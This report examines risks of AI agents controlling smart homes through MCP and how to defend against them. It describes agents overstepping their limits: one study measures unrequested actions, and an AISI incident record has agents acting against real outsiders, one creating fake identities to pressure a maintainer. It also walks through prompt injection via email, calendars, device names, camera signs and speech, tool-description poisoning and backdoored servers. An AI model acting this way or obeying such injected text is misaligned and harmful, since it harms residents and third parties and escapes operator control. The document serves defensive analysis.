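Gemini controlled the devices through Google's own integration, so neither attack used MCP. The first two steps are almost the same with MCP. An agent with a calendar or mail tool receives text that strangers wrote, and the model may follow it. Google Cloud warns of the same risk with its own MCP servers, in advice for coding agents that includes emails and calendar entries among its examples.

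Attackers may be able to use a calendar to control home devices even more easily through an ordinary MCP host than through Gemini. Gemini had barriers between its agents, which the attackers had to work around. In an ordinary MCP host, results from the calendar server and requests to the home server pass through the same model, so an attacker may not need to wait for the user to say "thank you" unless the host adds its own barrier.

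In the last step, the model would call `run_home_actions` on Google's server, or a comparable tool in Home Assistant, instead of Gemini's Google Home agent, with a similar effect. Google's block on unlocking doors would still apply on its platform, but it is unclear whether that block also covers a motorized window.

The attacks that opened Zoom or a browser depended on Gemini's permissions on an Android phone, so they don't transfer directly to other agents. Google's fixes, the stronger confirmations and the classifier, are also part of Gemini, so someone who connects Claude or OpenClaw to Google Home relies on whatever defences that host has. An attack that Google has stopped in its own assistant could therefore still work against another agent in the same house.

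### Device names and event logs

A home agent without access to email can still read text written by strangers, because device data can contain it. To operate a lamp, the agent needs the lamp's name, which a person or other software chose. An installer, a former housemate or a guest with access to the app could replace a name such as "hall lamp" with instructions to the agent. Some device data also changes without anyone in the home editing it. In Home Assistant, for instance, a media player's state can include the title of whatever is playing, which the publisher wrote.

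Google's server would return this text through `list_home_resources`, `list_home_states` and `list_home_history`. According to Google's help pages, the Google Home app also shows paying subscribers activity from other companies' lights, appliances and media devices. If the server returns the same entries, some of their text may come from those companies' devices or services.

In Home Assistant, the amount of text an agent can read depends on which tool sets the owner allows. The "Device control" set covers only entities that the owner has exposed to the voice assistant. The "Home Assistant" set gives the agent access to all entities, logs and history, and lets it perform any action. Both sets are on by default, and unless the owner changes this, the agent can still read the name of a device hidden from the voice assistant.

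The closest evidence comes from two ordinary software flaws. In October 2025, Home Assistant disclosed that an entity's name could carry a hidden script, and rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity. According to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 1453*, the energy dashboard inserted the name into the page without neutralizing it, so the script ran when somebody moved the mouse over a point on the graph. The same fault later turned up in another graph. PT Security's *Google · Android Auto · CVE-2026-33045* traces it to a sensor that reports a phone's remaining charging time. An attacker who renamed the sensor might have been able to take over the account of someone viewing its history.

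In both flaws, a browser ran the script and no language model was involved, so neither is prompt injection. But they show that attackers can use a device name to carry instructions into a home system, and that experienced developers overlooked this twice. The usual browser fix, which converts the few characters that mark a script into harmless text, wouldn't stop a sentence planted to instruct a language model.

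Outsiders normally can't write to device data, but a leaked password may let them. GitLab's *GHSA-g39v-cvjh-8fpf* (2026) describes how ha-mcp, with one optional feature on, left configuration backups readable without a login. Such backups often contain the password for MQTT, a messaging system that many devices use to report their names and readings.

### Text in front of a camera

A camera lets an attacker submit text without an account, an email address or a network connection. The attacker could hold up a sign, print a sentence on a parcel or leave a note facing the doorbell. The agent receives either the image itself or a description that the platform's own model has already written. A faithful description of the sign will include its words.

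An agent connected to Google Home can return the clips themselves, according to Constantin. They probably come through `list_home_history`.

The strongest evidence that signs can redirect machines comes from robotics. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested vehicles and drones that relied on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. It assumed an attacker who can't touch the machine or enter its software, but who knows its task and can try out signs on the same model beforehand. A search program selects the sign's wording and colours by testing combinations on sample images.

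The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the first task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the sign was on the dangerous one. In the second, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the sign was on a different vehicle. In the third, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians. The researchers also printed signs for a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle.

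The table gives the share of images for which the model chose the attacker's answer. For the first three tasks, the search program had not used these images.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
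| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the attack doesn't account for all of its errors. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign but far more with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading ability. If so, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer against this attack.

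The robot car's results come from photographs taken from its position, with different lighting and sign placements. Given one of these photographs, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and noted that driving on could cause a collision, but still decided to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The team also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when there was one it went to the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs.

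Writing an order on a board was less reliable. In the driving task, GPT-4o ignored a plain sign but obeyed one with the same words in different colours. For the drone landing, signs in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% after the program had also optimized their appearance. Overall, wording mattered more than appearance. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the examples the team tried, so a passer-by might not understand what a sign was for.

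These rates are a poor guide to the risk of attacks through a household camera. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. More importantly, the robots were already deciding where to go when they read the sign, so the sign only had to change that decision. If a home agent were describing the afternoon's footage, a sign would have to make it stop and begin a new action, such as opening the garage. That seems harder, though the calendar attack did it with text. An attacker outside a house also has less opportunity to test the attack beforehand, because they may not know which model the household uses or what the user will ask it.

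### Speech and loudspeakers

Speech usually reaches the model as the user's own words, which gives an attacker an advantage over sending an email. A microphone picks up a sentence, software transcribes it or passes the sound to the model, and the host puts it where the user's request belongs rather than in a tool result. Recorded sound, such as the audio in a doorbell clip, is an exception because the agent would receive it through the same tool as the picture.

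The household scenes recorded by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, show accidental forms of this problem, such as a television or a remark meant for somebody else. For deliberate attacks, Nassi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Bagdasaryan, Hsieh, Nassi and Shmatikov hid instructions in images and audio samples given to models. It is easier to attack a model through an audio file passed directly to it than through a microphone across a noisy kitchen, so the paper is better evidence that hidden instructions can influence a model than that any particular attack would work in a home.

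Gemini's voice assistant also turns on the microphone automatically after asking a question. SafeBreach used this to get replies from the user, who thought the question was harmless. A "yes" from another person in the room, or from a film, might also work if the assistant doesn't recognize voices, though SafeBreach doesn't report trying this.

An agent can also produce speech, such as the Google Home speaker message mentioned earlier, which it would presumably send through `run_home_actions`. If another company's assistant is listening in the same room, it could receive the message as a spoken request.

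Researchers have demonstrated the first half of this route, in which an assistant speaks an attacker's text aloud. In one of Nassi and colleagues' scenarios, Google Assistant read out abusive text from a calendar invitation, and in SafeBreach's work Gemini spoke false messages that appeared to come from the user's contacts. Neither team reports putting a second assistant within earshot. The second assistant would have to mistake the first one's voice for a person's, and in many products it would also have to hear its wake word.

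If that happened, the second assistant's records would contain the spoken command but not the email or invitation that led to it. Google's block on unlocking doors through MCP might not help, since the second assistant could reach the lock through its own connection. Whether the door opened would then depend on that assistant's rules, such as whether it requires a PIN.

### A summary of the day, step by step

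For example, a household agent might have tools for mail, cameras and home devices. The user is away for the night and asks, "What happened today?" One of the day's emails, sent by a stranger, includes a sentence asking the agent to turn on the bedroom heater.

1. The host sends the question and the tool descriptions to the model.
2. The model requests today's emails, and the mail server returns them. The stranger's sentence is now in the model's input, labelled as a tool result.
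3. The model requests the camera events. They show a delivery and a cat.
4. The model calls `list_home_history` and `list_home_resources` to find out which devices ran and what they are called. The heater appears in the reply.
5. **The data becomes an instruction.** The model should now write the summary. Instead, it writes a request to `run_home_actions` to switch on the heater, because the email asked for it.
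6. The host asks the user for approval, or sends the request immediately if the user has set the tool to "always allow".
7. The home server finds a valid token and well-formed inputs, and the heater comes on.
8. The model writes a summary of the day, which may or may not mention the heater.

Until step 5, the agent has only read an unwanted email, as a person might, but after that step there is a command that looks the same as one the user wanted. Nothing on the network changes at step 5. The sentence is the same as it was at step 2, and all three servers are working correctly.

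TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. The researchers connected Manus to Gmail and sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned its owner, but the researchers concluded that it had already begun to carry out the instruction when a separate security mechanism interrupted it. When they disguised the instruction as unusual computer code, Manus decoded it and ran it before giving any warning. The flaw has since been fixed.

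Late warnings of this kind are less useful in a house. If the host in the example notified the user after step 7, the heater would already be running in an empty bedroom, and the user would have to see the message and turn the heater off remotely.

The same sentence could reach the agent without the mail tool, either at step 3 on a sign held up to the doorbell or at step 4 in the name of a device. Removing the agent's access to mail would still help, because more people can reach the agent by email than by any other route. According to a Menlo report cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers have given an agent access to their email and 27% to their calendar.

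The user in this example asked only for information, so the agent had no reason to send a command to any device. If they had asked it to "deal with anything that came up today", they might have wanted it to switch on a heater in response to an email, and the model would have had much less basis for judging whether the email's instruction was legitimate.

### Known attacks and missing tests

As of mid-November 2026, there were no publicly known, confirmed prompt injection attacks on home agents outside experiments, and no published injection tests of Google Home MCP or Home Assistant's MCP server. When the calendar attack became public in August 2025, Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection as "exceedingly rare".

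Prompt injection has probably become more common since, at least in general use. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports, citing the security company Check Point, that detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. These figures are second-hand and cover AI systems of all kinds, and a detection isn't a successful attack. Better detection or researchers' own tests could also explain some of the increase.

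The lack of reported attacks on homes is only weak reassurance. Google opened its server in September 2026 to subscribers in one country willing to complete a laborious setup, so attackers have had few targets and little time. If an attacker turned on a heater at night, the victim might also blame a faulty schedule.

The missing tests may have been done but not yet published. SafeBreach reported its second attack to Google in August 2025 and described it publicly in June 2026, almost ten months later. A researcher who found a similar flaw in Google Home MCP during its first week could still be waiting for the fix.

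## Malicious tool servers, weak authentication and stolen tokens

A tool server's developer can attack an agent through the server's tool descriptions or its code. The host normally puts the descriptions into the model's input before the user asks anything, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the agent to read them, as an attacker who plants text in an email does. The user also chose the server and may have logged in to it. Even an honest developer can leave the server open to strangers or let someone steal the tokens it holds.

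### How a poisoned description misuses an honest tool

In tool poisoning, a server's author hides instructions to the model in a tool description. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, assume an attacker with no access beyond their own server. Suppose a user connects an agent to a home server and to a stranger's recipe server:

1. The recipe server lists a recipe search tool. Its description also contains an order to turn up the heating, presented as a necessary step before any other task.
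2. The host places this description in the model's input, next to the home server's honest ones.
3. The user asks for a soup recipe.
4. The model takes the order for part of its operating instructions and writes a call to the home server's heating tool.
5. The host sends the call with the home server's access token. The home server finds a valid token and well-formed inputs, and the heating comes on.

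The recipe server never contacts the home server and has no credential for it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses that authority on behalf of someone who has none. A weather server could do the same.

The attack can work without the recipe tool ever running, so requiring permission before every recipe search doesn't prevent it, though requiring confirmation before the heating tool runs might. Software that only records which tools ran would log an ordinary heating command.

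Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that is harder to notice, in which the model picks the right tool but fills in the attacker's values. Their example is an email sent to the wrong recipient. In a house, the user might ask for 19 degrees and the model might set the heating to 29. The user expects a heating command, so a confirmation that names the tool but not the temperature would look correct.

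Their test data give a rough idea of how models respond to poisoned descriptions. The cases come from MCPTox, a collection of such descriptions for real MCP servers. The small model Qwen3-8b followed the attacker in 68 of 812 valid calls (8%) without step-by-step reasoning and in 289 of 895 (32%) with it. Phi-4, also with reasoning, did so in 676 of 880 (77%). These results don't suggest that longer reasoning helps a model resist the attack. The researchers assembled the calls to test a detector, so the percentages aren't general success rates, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

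### Interference between servers in one session

Tool poisoning across servers has worked in at least one experiment with real software. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recounts a demonstration by the company Invariant Labs. The researchers connected a malicious server to a client that already used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious tool descriptions led the client to disclose WhatsApp messages without the user noticing or approving it. The heating example, which targets a device instead of messages, is based on reasoning and has not been demonstrated.

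Information can also leave the house this way. A weather tool might define an input for whether anyone is at home, supposedly to tailor the forecast. If the model has just read that information from the home server, it may fill in the field, and the input will pass the schema check. The NSA mentions a related risk with a weather server built without malicious intent. A developer deploys it without restrictions, and someone later repurposes it to handle sensitive data about the people or property at a location.

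Two servers can also offer tools with the same name. According to the NSA, MCP clients often have no way to specify a unique tool identifier, so a call meant for one server may reach the other. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the protocol's risks, along with persuasive tool descriptions that contain no hidden instructions but make a model prefer the attacker's tool. In a home, the attacker's tool might accept a request to arm the alarm, do nothing and report success, and the model would then tell the user that the alarm is on.

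### Home Assistant as the client

This mixture of tools can also arise without the Claude or ChatGPT app. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* describes an integration that connects Home Assistant, as a client, to an outside MCP server and passes that server's tools to Home Assistant's own conversation agent. The agent may run on a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, or on a local one.

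The suggested uses include a project tracker, a note-taking app, web search and a memory server, which stores information between conversations. All of them return text, some of which other people may have written. A memory server could return a planted sentence weeks after the conversation in which it was stored.

The conversation agent cannot use the new tools until the owner selects them in its settings. According to the instructions, the owner can also keep "Device control" selected so that the agent can still control the home. This is convenient, but it puts the outside tools' descriptions and the house's controls into the same input. Since the owner sets the tools for each conversation agent separately, it would be safer to give the outside tools to one agent and control of the devices to another.

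Home Assistant accepts tools from MCP servers but not their ready-made prompts or other MCP features, which leaves fewer ways for outside text to reach the agent. It reloads the list of tools every 30 minutes. The documentation describes the owner approving a server's set of tools but no second approval when the set changes, so an altered description could probably reach the agent within half an hour.

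### Servers that change after approval

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a harmful change to a server the user already trusts. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, so someone who inspected the tools at installation would have found nothing wrong.

The NSA considers this a general weakness of approval in MCP. Even when users must approve a server, it can often gain new functions or access new data later without asking again. Hosts don't interrupt the user for each change partly because most are legitimate improvements. A host could store a fingerprint of every description the user approved and ask again whenever one changes. This would catch the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration if the user read the new text carefully.

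Checking a tool's name, description and inputs for changes would not catch a change in the server's code, because the tool can keep all three while doing something different with each call. If the server runs on somebody else's computer, the user has no copy of the code to compare.

### The postmark-mcp case

A change of this kind happened in September 2025 to postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. The server was an outside developer's replica of a genuine one, published on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Koi Security, which disclosed the case, found that the package was secretly copying the messages.

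The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. The new version differed by one line, which blind-copied every email to the developer's address. Koi warned that the copies could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents (Security Boulevard, *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails*, 2025). A public malware database listed the package on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer has since deleted the package from npm.

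Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. It said the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor. According to The Hacker News' dates, this took only two days, so users may have trusted the package mostly because it had a familiar name and a version number that suggested maturity.

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads of the package, while Security Boulevard reports about 1,500 a week. Both can be right because the package was online only briefly. Neither figure measures how many people sent email with the malicious version.

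Koi complained that AI assistants run such tools without asking whether an email should go to an unknown address. A more cautious model probably wouldn't have helped here, because the server added the extra recipient after the model had requested an ordinary email. Neither the model nor a user reading a confirmation would have seen anything suspicious. A smart-home server could copy camera images or a record of who came home in the same way, and owners would have to inspect its code or network traffic to detect the copying.

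### Missing logins and long-lived tokens

Authorization is optional in MCP, and NSA reports that many servers omit authentication entirely. Anyone who can reach such a server can call its tools without deceiving a model. On a home network, a guest's phone or a hacked television can do this. NSA also finds that many of the servers that do require a login don't distinguish between callers who may only read and callers who may make changes.

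Far more people can reach servers on the internet. Home Assistant must be reachable from outside for Claude to connect to it, though its own MCP server requires a login. The NSA recommends regularly scanning networks for MCP servers that lack a login, have known flaws, or communicate with the internet when they shouldn't. One scan isn't enough because a server may move to a different port. The NSA names several standalone scanners, including MCP Scanner and Proximity, but doesn't estimate how many servers are exposed.

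When a server does use tokens, the risk depends partly on how long a stolen one keeps working. The NSA reads the protocol as recommending, but not requiring, that tokens expire, and as setting no common rules for renewing or cancelling them. People who run home servers have a reason to prefer long-lived tokens, because an expired login could stop the heating schedule in winter. But a former housemate who copied such a token could still use it months later. Changing the Wi-Fi password wouldn't stop them if the server is reachable from the internet. The owner would have to know the token exists and cancel it. How much a thief could do in the meantime depends on how narrow the token's permissions are.

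The NSA also warns about replayed messages, the danger in the earlier garage door example, because MCP doesn't guarantee that repeating a request has no further effect.

Part of this criticism is out of date, because the guidance dates from May 2026 and cites the 2025 specification. It warns that an attacker could hijack a session and impersonate the client. This no longer applies to servers that follow the July 2026 revision, which has no session numbers to steal, but older servers remain in use.

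### Published flaws in a home server

ha-mcp, the independent server for Home Assistant, shows how an honest project can expose a house. In 2026 security databases published at least four flaws in it:

| Date | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Who was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March (CVE-2026-32111) | The login consent form sent a request to any address entered in it | Find out which machines exist on the internal network | Users of the experimental OAuth login |
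| 12 March (CVE-2026-32112) | The same form displayed outside text without neutralizing scripts | Run a script in the owner's browser, if the owner followed a prepared link | Users of the experimental OAuth login |
| 14 May (GHSA-g39v-cvjh-8fpf) | Configuration backups went into a folder that needs no login | Download passwords, location coordinates and command definitions | Users who had turned on editing of configuration files |
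| 7 July (GHSA-q855-8rh5-jfgq) | Settings pages answered without a login on one network port | Change tool settings, delete or restore backups, alter approval rules | Users of the add-on before version 7.10.0 |

The first flaw let an outsider submit one internal address after another and learn from the error messages what was there, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-32111*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32111* (2026) says the main setup, with a private address and a stored Home Assistant token, was not affected. The second flaw also required the optional OAuth mode, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32112* (2026). *homeassistant-ai/ha-mcp* lists severity scores of 5.3 and 6.8 out of 10, both "medium". CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32112*, from Croatia's national computer security team, rates the second attack as complex to carry out but potentially serious for the victim's data. Version 7.0.0 fixed both flaws.

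The July flaw is the most troubling for physical safety. OffSeq notes that if the owner had switched on ha-mcp's approval rules, someone without a login could change them. An attacker could therefore remove the approval check before sending an injected command. The developers fixed this in version 7.10.0 by refusing requests to those pages unless they come through Home Assistant's own interface.

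These are all familiar web security mistakes, and none involves a language model. The same is true of a flaw that NSA describes in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers. Before version 0.14.1, the flaw let attackers run their own code on a developer's machine.

An owner who stayed on an old version of ha-mcp to avoid a malicious update like the one to postmark-mcp would have kept the open settings pages. But installing every update immediately leaves no time to check it. The *homeassistant-ai/ha-mcp* page lists 707 releases, with an average of eight hours between them. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes promptly and wait a few days before installing other updates, since somebody else may notice a problem first.

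### What NSA's guidance means for a home

NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 May as advice for organizations that use MCP in high-stakes or production settings. The agency thinks MCP's security currently depends more on careful implementation than on the protocol's guarantees. Much of the advice assumes a security department, but several recommendations also apply to homes.

The most useful measure here is to separate tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. NSA's example separates tools for public information, such as weather, from those that reach sensitive data. At home, this would mean using the recipe and weather servers in a different session from the home server, ideally in a different host. This keeps the poisoned description out of the input that leads to heating commands. It also prevents some of what people want from an agent, such as lowering the blinds when a hot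 afternoon is forecast.

NSA also advises choosing maintained projects, since the MCP project itself has archived many popular servers. It suggests running servers locally where possible, limiting each one to the files and networks it needs, restricting outgoing connections, and logging every call with its exact inputs. A rule that blocks connections to unknown addresses would stop a home server from sending out stolen images, even if the agent noticed nothing. The same rule would not have stopped postmark-mcp as easily, because the stolen copies left as part of ordinary email.

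The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures and expiry times to MCP messages, which would make altered or replayed commands detectable. However, a malicious server can still put a valid signature on its own poisoned tool description.

### SMCP: checking identity and policy

Hou and colleagues propose building the missing controls into the protocol. Their Secure Model Context Protocol (SMCP) starts with a registry. Every user, agent, tool server and model receives a 32-character identity code and a digital credential after its details have been verified. Both sides of a connection prove their identity before they exchange anything.

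Each call then carries a record of who asked for it, which agents passed it on, how risky the task is and how sensitive the data are. The tool service sends this record to a policy engine, a program that checks it against fixed rules. The engine permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions such as a rate limit or an extra identity check. A signed log records the decision and the result.

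The registry could have helped with postmark-mcp by refusing a stranger who used Postmark's name. It would also keep each server's version history, so a changed server couldn't pass as the old one. But a developer who registers under their own name can still add a malicious line of code later, and someone has to examine the new version to find it. It is unclear who would do this for a volunteer project that publishes several releases a day.

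Tool poisoning is harder for SMCP to handle. In the recipe example, the record would accurately show a request from the user, passed on by the user's registered agent to the heating tool. The record has no field for the recipe description that prompted the request, so the policy engine would receive the same chain as for a genuine request. Hou and colleagues rely on the registry to admit only verified tools and on the engine to check tool descriptions, so one of these checks would still have to recognize the hidden instruction. A rule requiring extra verification for any large change in temperature would still help, whatever caused the request.

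Hou and colleagues have not reported an implementation of SMCP, an attack against one, or the delay that its checks would add, though a reference implementation is among their next goals. They illustrate the proposal with an agent that queries sales figures, and match 26 types of risk to the parts of SMCP that should reduce them.

### MindGuard: tracing which text led to a call

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from inside the model. When a language model produces a word, it assigns a weight to each earlier piece of text, known as attention. MindGuard uses these weights to estimate which parts of the input influenced a tool call:

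1. It marks the user's request, each tool description and any earlier results in the input, and the tool name and arguments in the output.
2. It combines the weights from the model's layers and discards pieces of text that attract attention whatever the task is.
3. For each marked part of the input, it squares the remaining weights and adds them up to get that part's influence on the call.
4. It compares the influence of every tool that the model did not call with the influence that should be there:

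   ratio = influence of the uncalled tool ÷ (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool)

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard reports the call as poisoned and identifies the uncalled tool as the source. In the recipe example, the recipe tool's description should strongly influence a heating call, while the request for soup should have little influence.

The team tested seven configurations of five open models on MCPTox cases, and added calls from a second dataset with no poisoned descriptions. The threshold determines how many attacks MindGuard catches and how often it raises a false alarm. These are the results for Qwen3-8b without step-by-step reasoning:

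| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms with a poisoned description present | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

There were only 68 poisoned calls for this model, and the strictest setting missed six of them. The study's main result, an average precision of 94% to 99%, covers all thresholds and uses harmless calls from clean sessions. When the harmless calls also had a poisoned description in the input, the range was 82% to 98%. This second test is closer to conditions in a home where a malicious server stays connected for weeks and most commands are still genuine. MindGuard identified the right tool in at least 95% of the attacks it detected, and the check took less than a second on a server with a powerful graphics processor.

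Someone who connects Claude to a house cannot run MindGuard, because it needs the model's internal weights. Anthropic could run it, as could an owner who hosts an open model at home. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to steer a model without attracting its attention, but they call this a heuristic, not a proof. They did not test descriptions written to evade the detector.

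MindGuard treats strong influence from an uncalled tool as suspicious, although legitimate servers also rely on such influence. The hypothetical lamp tool described earlier instructs the model to call `list_lights` first. If the model follows that instruction, the lamp tool has influenced a call to another tool, and MindGuard might raise an alarm. MindGuard also doesn't cover a malicious tool that the model calls for a legitimate reason. With postmark-mcp, the user's request and the correct tool would have fully explained the call, and the theft happened after the model had made it.

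## Harmful actions without an attacker

An agent can cause harm in a home even when no tool server is malicious, every login works and nobody has planted instructions in the text the agent reads. It can choose the wrong device, attempt a request that is impossible or unsafe at that moment, do more than the user asked, or rely on a sensor reading that is old or wrong.

Researchers study these failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, usually run in simulated homes where mistakes do no harm. The scores are good evidence of which requests cause trouble, but they don't reliably predict how often an agent will fail in a particular house.

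### Choosing the wrong device

Suppose a user in a home office asks an agent to turn on "the heater", and the platform lists one heater in the office and another in a child's bedroom. If the agent picks the bedroom heater, nothing about the command looks wrong. Untidy device lists make this mistake more likely. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) describes having Claude search his system for ghost entries and inconsistent names after years of adding and dropping devices had left it a mess.

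*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tests 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In tasks that involve changing something, the agent must produce the right final state and leave every other device alone, so turning on the correct heater but also an unwanted lamp counts as a failure. The table gives success rates for three of the strongest models when they looked up and operated devices through tools, much as an MCP agent does.

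| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple command | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices, or devices that meet a condition | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| Vague request | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Automation triggered by a time or event | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% |
| Average of all seven types | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% |

A 6% failure rate on simple commands can include errors other than operating the wrong device. When the team analyzed the errors of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common was output in the wrong format, which a real platform would often reject without operating any device. The models they compared by home size also did worse in larger homes, which have more devices to confuse.

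The low scores for automations are more worrying, because a mistaken automation repeats until somebody notices it, while a mistaken command takes effect only once, usually when the user is paying attention.

### Requests that are impossible or unsafe at the time

People misspeak and forget which devices they own. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 170,000 instructions for 100 virtual homes, many of them requests for a device or function that doesn't exist. The correct response to these is to report an error. In a test of 97 requests that each involved several devices and were invalid in every part, GPT-4o, then a leading model, handled none correctly. It handled 62% correctly after the researchers added four worked examples to its prompt. The zero is partly due to strict scoring, because a single missed error failed the whole request and GPT-4o did catch many of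 the individual errors.

Those scores are now out of date, but later models still have trouble with impossible requests. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 short episodes, half of which contained a request the agent could not fulfil. GPT-5.1 correctly declined 92% of impossible commands for a specific device. When the user only expressed a need, such as a warmer room, it recognized and explained the problem in 50% of the impossible cases. There were 50 episodes of each kind, so small differences between models mean little, but this 42-point gap is large.

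An impossible request can also lead an agent to operate the wrong device. In one episode, the user asked to raise the kitchen temperature with a heat pump, but the kitchen didn't have one, and GPT-4.1 ran the living-room heat pump instead. Seo and colleagues found that in cases like this the model had often detected the problem and acted anyway.

Other requests are possible but dangerous because of the state of the home. For example, starting a microwave is dangerous if there is a metal spoon inside. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on such hazards. The models first judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe, from a written description of the surroundings. They then planned 243 longer household tasks for an embodied agent, one that acts through a body such as a robot's. Each scene contained 12 potential hazards on average, and every task had at least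 one safe solution. To succeed, a model had to complete the task without triggering a hazard or leaving one behind, such as a burner still on.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognized | Safe actions recognized | Tasks completed safely, basic prompt | Tasks completed safely, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
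| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 16.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

Most of these models recognized an unsafe action when asked about it directly, but often included one in their own plans. Giving them safety guidelines and examples of safe plans made their plans safer. Having them review their plans helped some models further, but GPT-5 mini's task completion rate, counting both safe and unsafe completions, fell from 80% to 61% with the review.

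The hazards included dirty plates and open cupboards, so these percentages are not rates of fire or injury. However, the test was easier than a real home in one respect, because the models received a complete and accurate description of the scene. An agent connected to Google Home or Home Assistant would rarely have data about what is inside the microwave.

### Doing more than the user asked

A user might ask an agent why the electricity bill is so high. The agent finds the smart plug that uses the most power and, trying to help, switches it off, which cuts power to the freezer. The user wanted an explanation, and the agent could have given one without switching anything off.

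*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines this behaviour in agents that write and run software, using harmless tasks that an agent can complete without exceeding what the user authorized. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with four agent products and six underlying models. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do, and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the statement itself rather than inferring the limits from the task. People who talk to a home agent seldom include such a statement; for example, someone asking about a bill wouldn't think to add that the freezer must stay on.

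The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much more serious case in its own work. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The overall rate was 8% of runs, but it was about 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) and much lower for the other models.

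In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task.

The test conditions contributed to this. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But some agents exceeded those limits even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

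The coding study and the AISI incident show that an agent can use access in ways its operator never intended, without any attacker prompting it. Neither involved control of physical devices, and their percentages don't measure how often a home agent would overstep. The AISI case also suggests that agents are more likely to overstep when a task seems impossible, and such tasks arise in homes too. If a user wants the bedroom at 22 degrees by six o'clock and the heat pump is already at full power, an agent with access to every smart plug could turn on a portable heater that the user never mentioned.

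### Old and false sensor readings

If a temperature sensor's battery dies, the platform may keep reporting its last reading, say 15 degrees. An agent told to keep the room at 20 would then go on heating even after the room had reached 26. The request is reasonable and the agent has picked the right device, so the only error is the outdated reading.

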